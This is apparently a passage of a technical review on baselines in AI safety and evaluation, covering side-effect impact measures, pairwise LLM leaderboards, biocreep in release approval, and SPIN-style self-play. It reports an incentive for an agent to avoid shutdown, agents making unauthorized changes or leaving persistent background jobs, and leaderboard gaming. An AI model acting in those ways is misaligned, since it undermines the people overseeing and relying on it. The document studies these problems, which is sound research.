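AdamShimi also suggested comparing each outcome with the current state. Turner objected that this would give the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off, because a running agent would count its own shutdown as a large change. Turner instead proposed training a simple policy that behaves normally and using it in place of inaction as the baseline.

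Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on impact measures, instead concluded from the example that a measure needs information about what objects in the world mean to treat a pedestrian's death as bad and a pigeon's taking flight as fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure can separate these cases because killing a pedestrian removes far more options than startling a pigeon, but she conceded that impact measures are unlikely to work without any such information.

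### Paying to limit one's own options

Armstrong also argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would accept a loss now to limit its later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight steps away. The penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. When the robot is n steps from the red button, it could get a discounted reward of γⁿ for reaching it, and the penalty applies to every change in this amount.

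The direct route to the blue button starts seven steps from the red one, passes within three steps of it and ends seven steps away. The attainable reward rises from γ⁷ to γ³ and then falls back to γ⁷, so the total penalty is 2(γ³ − γ⁷), or 0.50 when γ = 0.9.

Now suppose the robot can block its own southward movement for a while without using any time. It needs to go south to reach the red button but not the blue one. If the block delays its earliest possible arrival at the red button from 7 steps to 20, the robot receives a single penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9²⁰ = 0.36 for this loss of ability. While the block lasts, walking toward the blue button doesn't change when the robot could reach the red one, so it receives no further penalty. The robot does better by disabling a movement it never meant to use, because the penalty depends on what it could do.

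The title of Armstrong's post refers to the inaction and initial-state baselines, but the text argues mainly about the stepwise baseline and then extends the argument to the other two. Under those two baselines, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button. The real robot is penalized whenever it is closer than that, and it can avoid the penalty by making sure it couldn't reach the button in fewer than seven steps. Since the argument applies to all three baselines, it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

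If the block is part of the environment's state, the agent isn't strictly inconsistent, since it follows a single objective that favors the block, but this is hardly better for a designer. More generally, as Naiff and Goel discuss, a baseline defined by the agent's own inaction may miss effects that the agent produces through other systems.

### Replacing inaction with a safe policy

For the driving agent, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a default policy such as following the road. The baseline would then contain an intact car and a full cup of coffee, so a spill would incur the full penalty. But someone has to write that policy for each task, which Lindner and colleagues note takes expert knowledge and time and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

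The two groups also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent the default, even if the default turns out badly, because the agent isn't to blame for outcomes it didn't cause. Both views make inaction the baseline for a cleaning robot in a quiet room, but only Lindner and colleagues' view gives a usable stepwise baseline for an agent driving a car.

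### Future tasks

The same paper's extra reward for staying able to complete future tasks rests on the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want something else done in the same environment afterwards. Each future task consists of reaching some state. To prevent interference, the paper adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. In a world without chance events, future task i contributes an amount proportional to

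γ^max( N, N′ ),

where N is the number of steps the real agent would need to complete the task from its current state, and N′ is the number the reference agent would need from its own.

If the agent breaks a vase, the number of steps it needs (N) is infinite for every task that requires the vase, so those tasks contribute nothing. If a diner eats the sushi while the reference agent stands idle, the reference agent's step count (N′) is infinite for every task that requires the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. The exponent is the larger of the two counts, so it is still ten if the reference agent needs ten steps and the real agent needs only four. In a deterministic world, this scoring gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

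The reference agent starts at the beginning of the episode, so the door is closed in the baseline and the actual agent has a reason to close it. The unwanted kind of offsetting also returns, and the paper relies on the task reward to prevent it.

The experiments included a puzzle in which an agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck against walls on the way. With three boxes, an agent without the future-task reward caused three side effects per episode, as did an agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. Adding a future-task reward estimated by a neural network cut this to 1.04. Calculating the reward exactly required more memory than was available, even on this small puzzle.

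Chance events remain an unsolved problem. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let this happen on those occasions and keep the vase safe on the others, so the baseline has to match what would have happened on each particular occasion, not an average over all of them. Designers can do this in a simulator by rerunning the same random numbers, but they have no equivalent in the real world.

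### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off the same person would have been under a default action. Harm is the expected value of

max( 0, U(default) − U(actual) ),

where U is the person's utility. In their main example, half of untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive, 30 points more than with no treatment. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 saves 40% and kills 10% who would have lived, so its harm is 0.1.

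The max stops the default from canceling out, as it does in relative reachability. Without it, only the difference in average survival would count, and the two treatments would score the same. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, so any positive λ favors treatment 1. In a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, they find that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%.

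The right default depends on the question. No treatment is the right default for judging whether a drug is harmful, while the standard treatment is the right default for judging whether a doctor did harm by withholding it. Richens and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, but the designer of an agent that acts on its own must make that choice in advance. Their definition of harm also covers only a single action, which leaves open whether the default should restart after each action in a sequence.

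Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person may count as harmed. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and another available action could have led to a better outcome. Unlike a stepwise baseline, a fixed level doesn't shift to include the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes finds too much harm and sometimes too little. If a patient dies after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2, treatment 1 counts as harmful, even though it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. If a thief takes someone's money and a friend replaces it, the victim ends at the default level, so the theft counts as harmless unless the default is set higher than what the victim began with. These criticisms come from one side of a continuing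 dispute. Both definitions, like the one by Marklund and colleagues, require knowledge of what people value.

### Larger environments

Researchers soon moved beyond the small gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. Agents trained only for reward performed well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The gridworld experiments had used randomly generated rewards, but learning values for those in SafeLife would have taken far too much experience.

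In SafeLife, a small disturbance can keep spreading long after the agent has left. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the final score therefore averages the state of the world over a series of steps after the episode ends, much as an inaction rollout would.

Chaotic environments are hard for any baseline that follows a single imagined history. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action in such an environment makes the world diverge from the baseline. A strong penalty for divergence then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one fails to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that chance disturbances average out.

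### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents mostly avoids imagined histories. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a benchmark of office tasks, uses its list of authorized changes as the reference point. Its checking program replays the agent's changes on the initial state only to check whether the task succeeded. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of those runs included a change visible outside the organization, such as a stray email to a customer.

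The list stays fixed throughout the task, so an earlier unauthorized change can't become part of this reference point, and undoing the change doesn't erase it from the record. But the benchmark measures whether the agent had permission, not how much harm followed, and people can disagree about permission. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority.

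In a follow-up test on three models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but the task completion rate fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An impact penalty involves a similar tradeoff between caution and usefulness.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and computer files. It counts reported harm instead of measuring deviation from a baseline state. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Some of that harm could not be offset, since nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

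*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes delayed effects in agents that operate computers and judges the agents' changes against what a harmless request called for. An agent asked to keep something up to date may set up a background job that keeps running long after the task is over. Requests worded to require this kind of persistence made up 17.6% of the altered requests in the paper's analysis.

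A stepwise penalty would treat such a job like the open door. With rollouts, it would penalize the agent for the job's predicted effects when the agent created the job. Afterwards, the running job would be part of the baseline, and the agent would have no reason to remove it. An inaction baseline would give it a reason, and so could a task specification that requires the agent to stop any job it started.

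## Fixed and changing comparison models in pairwise evaluation

An evaluation that compares each new model only with its predecessor misses earlier declines in quality, as a stepwise baseline does, because the predecessor already includes them. Comparing every model with one fixed opponent avoids this problem, but the results become less informative as models become much better than that opponent.

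### One opponent for every model

In AlpacaEval, each model answers the same 805 requests. For every request, a judge model sees the new answer and the comparison model's answer in random order and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of requests on which the judge prefers the new answer, with identical answers counting half. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the comparison model and GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo in both roles.

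Arena-Hard works in much the same way with harder prompts, and its judge also grades how clearly one answer beats the other. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results from the first version, which compared 72 models' answers to 500 prompts with those of GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4. Version 2.0 appears to use o3-mini for comparison. NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's evaluation library, uses o3-mini settings for it, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* gives o3-mini exactly 50, the score a model gets when compared with itself.

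A new comparison model changes every score, even if no model's answers have changed. The first AlpacaEval leaderboard gave GPT-4 a win rate of 95.3% against text-davinci-003, or odds of about 20 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any other model's odds against GPT-4 are therefore a twentieth of its odds against text-davinci-003. If GPT-4 had become the comparison model, the scores would have changed as follows:

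| Model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Predicted win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude | 88.4% | 27.3% |
| ChatGPT | 86.1% | 23.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% | 10.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 1.7% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between GPT-4 and Claude grows from 7 points to 23, while the gap between Vicuna and Alpaca shrinks from 44 points to 9. This calculation can't convert real scores from the first version of AlpacaEval to version 2.0, because the judge changed along with the comparison model.

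Evaluators can link two scales by testing some models against both comparison models with the same judge. If a model beats the old comparison model 88% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, it leads the old one by two units and the new one by zero, so the new comparison model is two units stronger. The linking models should be close in strength to both comparison models, because estimates of the lead are less precise at extreme win rates. With 805 requests, the standard error of the lead is about 0.07 units at a win rate of 50% and about 0.25 units at 98%.

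### Strong opponents make poor yardsticks

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of comparison model matters on Arena-Hard v2.0. Five open-weight judges compared the answers of 22 models in every possible pairing, which took 866,250 judgments. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models once using all the pairings, then 22 more times, each time using only the comparisons with one of the models.

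They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as judge:

| Comparison model | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
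| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

Using Gemma as the comparison model put 5 of the 231 model pairs in a different order from the all-pairs ranking, while using o3 did so for 21. The strongest model in the study, o3, was the worst choice on both measures. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, had the second-lowest agreement with the all-pairs ranking, and models of middling strength did best.

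The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. Agreement of 0.581 means about one pair in five was ranked in the opposite order, and 0.324 means about one in three. (Don-Yehiya and colleagues report the gap between best and worst as 0.19 in their text but 0.26 in their table.) Even DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking reached only 0.495, and six of the single comparison models did better. Most of the disagreement with people must therefore come from the judge or the prompts, and some of the differences among middling models are probably due to chance.

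Still, the choice of comparison model affected agreement with the human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge. With all-pairs rankings, agreement ranged from 0.333 to 0.514 across the five judges, a spread of 0.18. For any one judge, agreement differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst comparison models.

A prompt helps rank two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the comparison model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call such a prompt informative for that pair. Averaged over all pairs, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the comparison model and 61% with o3-mini, the highest figure in the study. If the judge could only declare a win or a loss, a prompt could be informative for at most about half of the pairs. When k of 21 models beat the comparison model, k · (21 − k) pairs receive different verdicts, which is at most 110 of 210. Arena-Hard's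 judge can exceed this limit because it also distinguishes slight wins from clear ones.

The figure for o3 relies heavily on that distinction. On the two-thirds of prompts where o3 beat every other model, its opponents differ only in how badly they lost. If only wins and losses counted, at most about a sixth of the comparisons could be informative. The rankings in the table ignore these margins, which helps explain why o3 did so badly.

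The researchers also calculated how many prompts it takes to tell two models apart. Suppose the better model gets the better verdict on 55% of informative prompts. A one-sided test at the 5% significance level needs 617 informative prompts to detect this four times out of five. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3-mini as the comparison model and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. If the better model wins 60% of informative prompts, a total of 251 prompts is enough with o3-mini and 341 with o3. With an average comparison model, a test that also uses the size of the difference between verdicts reduces the number of prompts needed for the 55% case from 1,143 to 930.

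Adding prompts doesn't fully make up for a poor choice of comparison model. With about 600 prompts, the typical single-opponent ranking agreed with people nearly as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but the ranking that used o3 as the opponent still agreed with them much less.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are only three models, since that takes no more judgments than testing each against a fourth. To rank a larger group, they recommend picking a comparison model from the middle of the group and checking it on a small sample first. Ten prompts and three models were enough to predict how informative each candidate comparison model would be, with a correlation above 0.86.

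But the middle of the range of models shifts as new models arrive, so evaluators who want to keep telling the best models apart have to replace the comparison model periodically and link the old scores to the new ones.

### When quality gaps don't add up

Linking scores through a third model works only if quality gaps are additive, and Xu and colleagues found that they are not always. On AlpacaEval's requests, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their contests evenly. GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should have had the same rate, but it had 72%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ties with GPT-4o when GPT-4o is the comparison model but leads it by four percentage points when Claude 3 Opus is.

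Chance may explain part of this gap, because a win rate near 70% on AlpacaEval has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the researchers also ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline, and only a fifth of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. Between any two lists, 61% of models kept their rank on average. The researchers found no cycles in the models' overall win rates when the judge saw each pair in both orders. The ranks changed because the gaps between models were not additive and because models with nearly equal win rates easily swap ranks.

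Their remedy is a round-robin tournament in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results. With an adjustment for answer length, this raised agreement with Chatbot Arena from a Kendall's tau of 0.821 to 0.863, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order instead of 17. For this ranking, correcting the judge's preference for long answers made a much larger difference than adding opponents, since AlpacaEval's agreement was only 0.632 without the length adjustment.

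A full round-robin requires many more matches as the number of models grows. To reduce that number, Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which estimates a new model's strength after each match and picks the next opponent close to that estimate, much like a binary search. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a newcomer needs 5 opponents instead of 19, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

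### Ratings from a changing pool

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, has no fixed comparison model. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The organizers then fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, so the reference point for each model is the whole pool of opponents.

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the organizers must choose one by convention. Suppose three models have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a fourth joins with a score of 3. If the weakest model is set to 0, the first three keep their scores. If the average is set to 0, their scores fall from −1, 0 and 1 to −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, even though their chances of beating one another haven't changed.

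Pinning one model makes scores comparable over time, provided that model doesn't change. But developers can update a model they offer online without changing its name. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the organizers had been counting votes for the March and June versions of GPT-4 as votes for a single model. They separated the two when they replaced the leaderboard's original Elo ratings with Bradley-Terry scores.

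Elo, a rating system from chess, adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result and recent games count for more. This suits chess players because their strength changes, but a saved model checkpoint has a fixed strength, so a method that weights all votes equally makes better use of the data. The leaderboard kept Elo's scale, on which one Bradley-Terry unit is about 174 points and a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate.

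### Uneven sampling and retired models

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, it wouldn't matter how often each pair of models met. Extra votes would make scores more precise without pushing them up or down. When quality gaps don't add up, however, the schedule affects the scores. With the win rates that Xu and colleagues found, a Bradley-Terry fit gives GPT-4-Turbo the following leads over GPT-4o:

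| Schedule | GPT-4-Turbo's lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| The two never meet, and each plays only Claude 3 Opus | 33 points |
| All three pairs meet equally often | 10 points |
| The two meet ten times as often as the other pairs | 1 point |

Some models appear in far more Chatbot Arena contests than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million contests and 243 models. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the contests, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. The organizers had earlier proposed giving priority to pairs whose relative strength was most uncertain.

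*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator LMArena, says that LMArena deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This practice also pairs the leading models with one another unusually often.

Retirement creates a different problem because a retired model keeps a score based on an older mix of prompts. The old votes would remain good evidence of the model's strength if the prompts stayed the same, but the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the organizers officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena has since promised to mark retired models.

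Retiring a model can also distort the scores of the models that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 contests came mostly from the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted gradually toward the second. When D retired halfway through, the final ranking put B and C higher and A and D lower than when D stayed. B kept its credit for beating D on the first task and never faced D on the second. The researchers gave the models opposite strengths on the two tasks, so the simulation shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is on the real leaderboard.

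If enough models are retired, the pool can split into groups with no comparisons linking them, even through shared opponents. Adding a constant to every score in one group then leaves the predictions for all observed comparisons unchanged, so the votes no longer determine which group is stronger. If two groups have been compared but one won every contest, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. To get finite scores that are comparable across all models, each group must have at least one win over the other for every way of dividing the models into two groups.

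Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about private testing, in which a developer enters several unreleased variants and publishes a score only for the one it releases. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for these scores overlap, but a developer who can publish the highest of many scores benefits from this kind of chance variation.

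LMArena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a 51.6% win rate against an equally strong model. LMArena also says the advantage fades as new votes come in. But a model that is retired early stops receiving the votes that would correct its score.

Developers whose models appear more often also receive more of the visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a model as judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the live leaderboard. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's authors work at Cohere,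 which enters its own models.

### Comparing each release with the last

Developers can also use the preceding release as the comparison model. It is usually close in strength to the new one, so the comparison detects small differences, and the result helps customers decide whether to upgrade. However, if the rule for approving a release tolerates small losses to the preceding one, those losses can add up over several releases.

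Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests, and its developer approves any new release whose refusal rate is at most two points below that of the previous release. The next five releases refuse 96%, 94%, 92%, 90% and 88%. Each passes, yet the refusal rate has fallen by ten points and the model now complies with six times as many dangerous requests. If the developer had compared every release with the original 98%, the second new release, at 94%, would have failed.

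A standard fixed at the start doesn't protect later improvements. If later releases reach 99.5%, a rule tied to the original model would still allow a fall to 96%. Comparing each release with the best one so far would protect such gains, although the best measured score is often partly luck. A developer could also require each release to pass tests against both its predecessor and the original model.

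The burden of proof also matters. Some developers might block a release only when it is statistically significantly worse than its predecessor. With 200 test requests and refusal rates around 95%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a real two-point decline about three times in four, and a smaller test would miss it more often. The safer rule requires evidence that any decline is smaller than the allowed margin, so an uninformative test blocks the release.

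### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline biocreep. Once an effective drug exists for a serious disease, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the current one. The new drug passes a non-inferiority trial if the results rule out its being worse than the current drug by more than a set margin. It can then become the standard for the next trial.

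Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated 1,000 chains of 11 trials for each setting. In the first trial, a new drug was tested against a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the outcome the drug was meant to prevent at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Every later drug had to show that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect. A drug that passed replaced the standard if its estimated effect was larger. They called a drug ineffective if its placebo-to-drug ratio of rates was 1.1 or less.

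When each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 6.0% of chains in any setting led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings fewer than 1% did. When the effects declined steadily from trial to trial, the maximum rose to 16.3%. The decline came from a falling share of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs, perhaps because those who responded to existing treatments had stopped joining trials.

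A declining effect is dangerous because researchers in a chain of trials never compare the new drug with a placebo. They instead add its measured advantage over the standard to the standard's estimated advantage over a placebo. If the standard has become less effective since that estimate, a new drug that merely matches it still gets credit for the older, larger effect. Larger trials, with five times as many recorded outcomes, gave only partial protection, lowering the highest rate from 16.3% to 10.2%.

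Two settings differed only in whether new drugs' effects followed the current standard as it changed. In both, patients' response to the drugs declined over time, and new drugs differed little from one another. No chain led to the approval of an ineffective drug when the new drugs' effects clustered at a fixed level slightly below the first drug's. When they clustered the same distance below the current standard's, 23.3% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and 12.7% to the approval of a drug worse than a placebo.

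The moving standard can also help. When new drugs varied widely and their average effect followed the current standard, 2.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug, compared with 6.6% when the average stayed at the first drug's level. Some new drugs were much better than the standard, and once one replaced it, later drugs tended to be better too. For AI releases, the same margin may therefore be harmless if quality varies in both directions, but dangerous if each release gives up a little safety for usefulness.

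*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) reached the less reassuring conclusion that the risk may be great even when each drug's effect stays constant. The findings probably differ mainly because this study counted a drug as harmful if it lost too much of the standard's effect, even if it still worked, as with an antibiotic for pneumonia that is clearly weaker than the best one available. The study recommends using the best available treatment as the standard, whereas Everson-Stewart and Emerson had found little difference between using the drug with the highest estimated effect and using the one most likely to let an ineffective drug pass.

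Real trials often use generous margins. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials. Assuming that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials were at least slightly worse than the standard, they found that a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56% chance of being worse. This figure depends on the assumption, and many of the losses would be small, but it covers only one step in a chain of comparisons.

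An insensitive trial also makes two treatments look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, if the requests in a safety test are so easy that both models refuse nearly all of them, the new model will pass even if it is much worse on harder ones.

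*A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine prevention drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled results. AI developers who have kept the original checkpoint can go further and retest it alongside each new release. An old recorded score is a weaker standard because attackers may since have found better ways to phrase dangerous requests. The original model might then no longer refuse 98% of them, and only testing both models on current requests would show how much of the decline is due to the new release.

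## Earlier checkpoints as opponents in self-play

A release rule that compares each model only with its predecessor can let quality decline slowly. Self-play makes the same comparison during training, because a model competes with an earlier checkpoint of itself and developers replace that checkpoint as the model changes. Replacing the opponent does little harm if a fixed set of good answers determines the winner. But if the winner depends only on which of the model's own answers a judge prefers, the model can beat each predecessor in turn and still return to its original behavior.

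### SPIN and its fixed target

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN that has such a fixed target. They began with an SFT model and the example answers from its fine-tuning. More fine-tuning on those answers barely helped, yet the model's own answers were still worse. SPIN therefore trains the model to tell the two kinds of answer apart. If π_t is the latest checkpoint, a round has two steps:

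1. Train a scoring function f to give the target answers higher scores than the answers π_t generates.
2. Find the policy whose answers score highest on f, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from π_t.

The optimum of the second step is proportional to π_t · exp( f/β ), so f equals β · log( π/π_t ) plus a constant. Substituting this into the first step merges the two into one loss:

L = E[ −log σ( β · [ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − log( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) ] ) ].

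This is the DPO loss with the target answer y as the preferred response and an answer y′ from the model's own checkpoint π_t as the rejected one. That checkpoint is both the opponent and the reference policy, and the newly trained policy takes over both roles in the next round.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, training stops only when the policy matches p, the distribution of the target answers. If the policy already matches p, then y and y′ come from the same distribution, and any change to the policy is as likely to narrow the gap in the bracket as to widen it. Because the loss curve bends upward, narrowing the gap raises the loss more than an equal widening lowers it, so the loss is lowest when the policy stays the same. If the policy doesn't match p, then switching to p would give an average gap of KL( p ‖ π_t ) + KL( π_t ‖ p ), which is positive. With a small enough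 β the loss is almost a straight line, so a positive average gap lowers it and π_t can't be the optimum.

If training solves a round exactly, the new policy is

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · ( p/π_t )^(1/β).

Each round multiplies the log of the ratio between policy and target by 1 − 1/β. Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% under the target distribution and 20% under the model. With β = 2, the model's probability rises to 50%, 67%, 74% and 77% over four rounds, approaching 80%. With β = 1, it reaches 80% in one round. With β = 0.25, it jumps to 99.99%, then falls almost to zero, and the swings keep growing. If every round is optimized fully, the process converges only when β is above 0.5. Training with a smaller β therefore has to stop well short of each round's optimum, and Chen and colleagues recommend raising β as the model nears the target.

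Repeatedly resetting the reference with a fixed reward makes the KL penalty vanish, but SPIN's implied reward, log(p/π_t), shrinks as the policy π_t approaches the target p. When the process converges, the rewards from all rounds, divided by β, add up to log(p/π₀), which is exactly enough to turn the initial policy π₀ into the target.

In the original experiments, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last almost nothing. Training longer in the first round didn't match the result of a second round, so new opponents helped. From the second round on, the training data also included answers from the previous round, so the opponent was in effect a mixture of two checkpoints. After two rounds, the SPIN model scored higher than a version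 of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well the model can perform. They describe the target answers as human, but the answers in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced, so the limit was the quality of another language model's answers.

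### Does the signal fade?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that SPIN's loss stops constraining the policy once the model's answers match the target answers, as SPIN intends. If an answer is identical to its target, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the loss is the same for every policy. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, SPIN's average score peaked in the third of five rounds and then fell.

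This argument requires identical answers, which is a stronger condition than equal distributions. Even a model that matched the target distribution perfectly would usually produce a different answer from the one in the data, and on such a pair the loss depends on the policy. At the start of every round, DPO's weight is 0.5 on each pair, however good the opponent is. As the opponent approaches the target distribution, the gradients from different pairs increasingly cancel. When the distributions match, they cancel on average but not exactly over 50,000 pairs, so two passes over the data can teach the model chance differences between the two sets of answers.

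The signal can also fade because the answers are too easy to tell apart. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the size of SPIN's gradient during training. It started near 10,000 and soon fell to about 0.0001, while the implied rewards grew very large. The loss behaves this way once the model separates nearly every pair by a wide margin. Both kinds of fading could contribute to the decline, and none of these experiments measures their effects separately.

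SPIN also shares DPO's fault that the loss can improve while the preferred answer, here the target answer, becomes less likely. In the SPACE experiments, this happens in SPIN's first round.

### Two repairs

SPACE replaces the gap with two separate terms. Writing r(y) for log( π(y | x)/π_t(y | x) ), and using one generated answer for each target answer, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( r(y) ) + log σ( −r(y′) ) ].

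This is the standard loss for a classifier that labels each answer as real or generated. If y and y′ are identical, the loss is 1.39 when the answer's probability stays the same and 2.25 when r moves to 2 or −2, so the pair now discourages the policy from changing that probability. If a round is solved exactly, the best r for each answer is log( p/π_t ), which makes the new policy equal to the target. SPIN with β = 1 has the same exact solution, so the two differ in how they behave before reaching it.

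T-SPIN, from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a second opponent that never changes. It compares the latest checkpoint's answer y′ with an answer y₀ from the initial model. It also drops the reference policy, because on nearly half of the training examples SPIN gave an answer a higher reward but a lower probability. With ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), the loss is

L = E[ ℓ( α · [ log π(y) − log π(y′) ] ) + w · ℓ( α · [ log π(y′) − log π(y₀) ] ) ].

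The experiments used α = 1, with w = 0 in the first round and 0.1 afterwards. Both papers report averages over ten tasks, but the tasks differ, so only rows with the same starting model are comparable:

| Starting model | Method | Start | Best round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 49.33 (third) | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B | SPACE | 48.42 | 52.43 (fifth) | 52.43 |
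| Zephyr-7B | SPIN | 38.56 | 41.14 (third) | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B | T-SPIN without the initial model's answers | 38.56 | 41.79 (fifth) | 41.79 |
| Zephyr-7B | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 43.47 (fifth) | 43.47 |

Both repairs kept improving after SPIN had peaked. But SPACE was already ahead after one round, at 50.18 against SPIN's 48.51, when the model's answers were still furthest from the target, so a signal that fades as the answers converge can't explain that lead. Generating three answers per target answer raised the first-round score to 51.25, but by the third round the extra answers made no difference.

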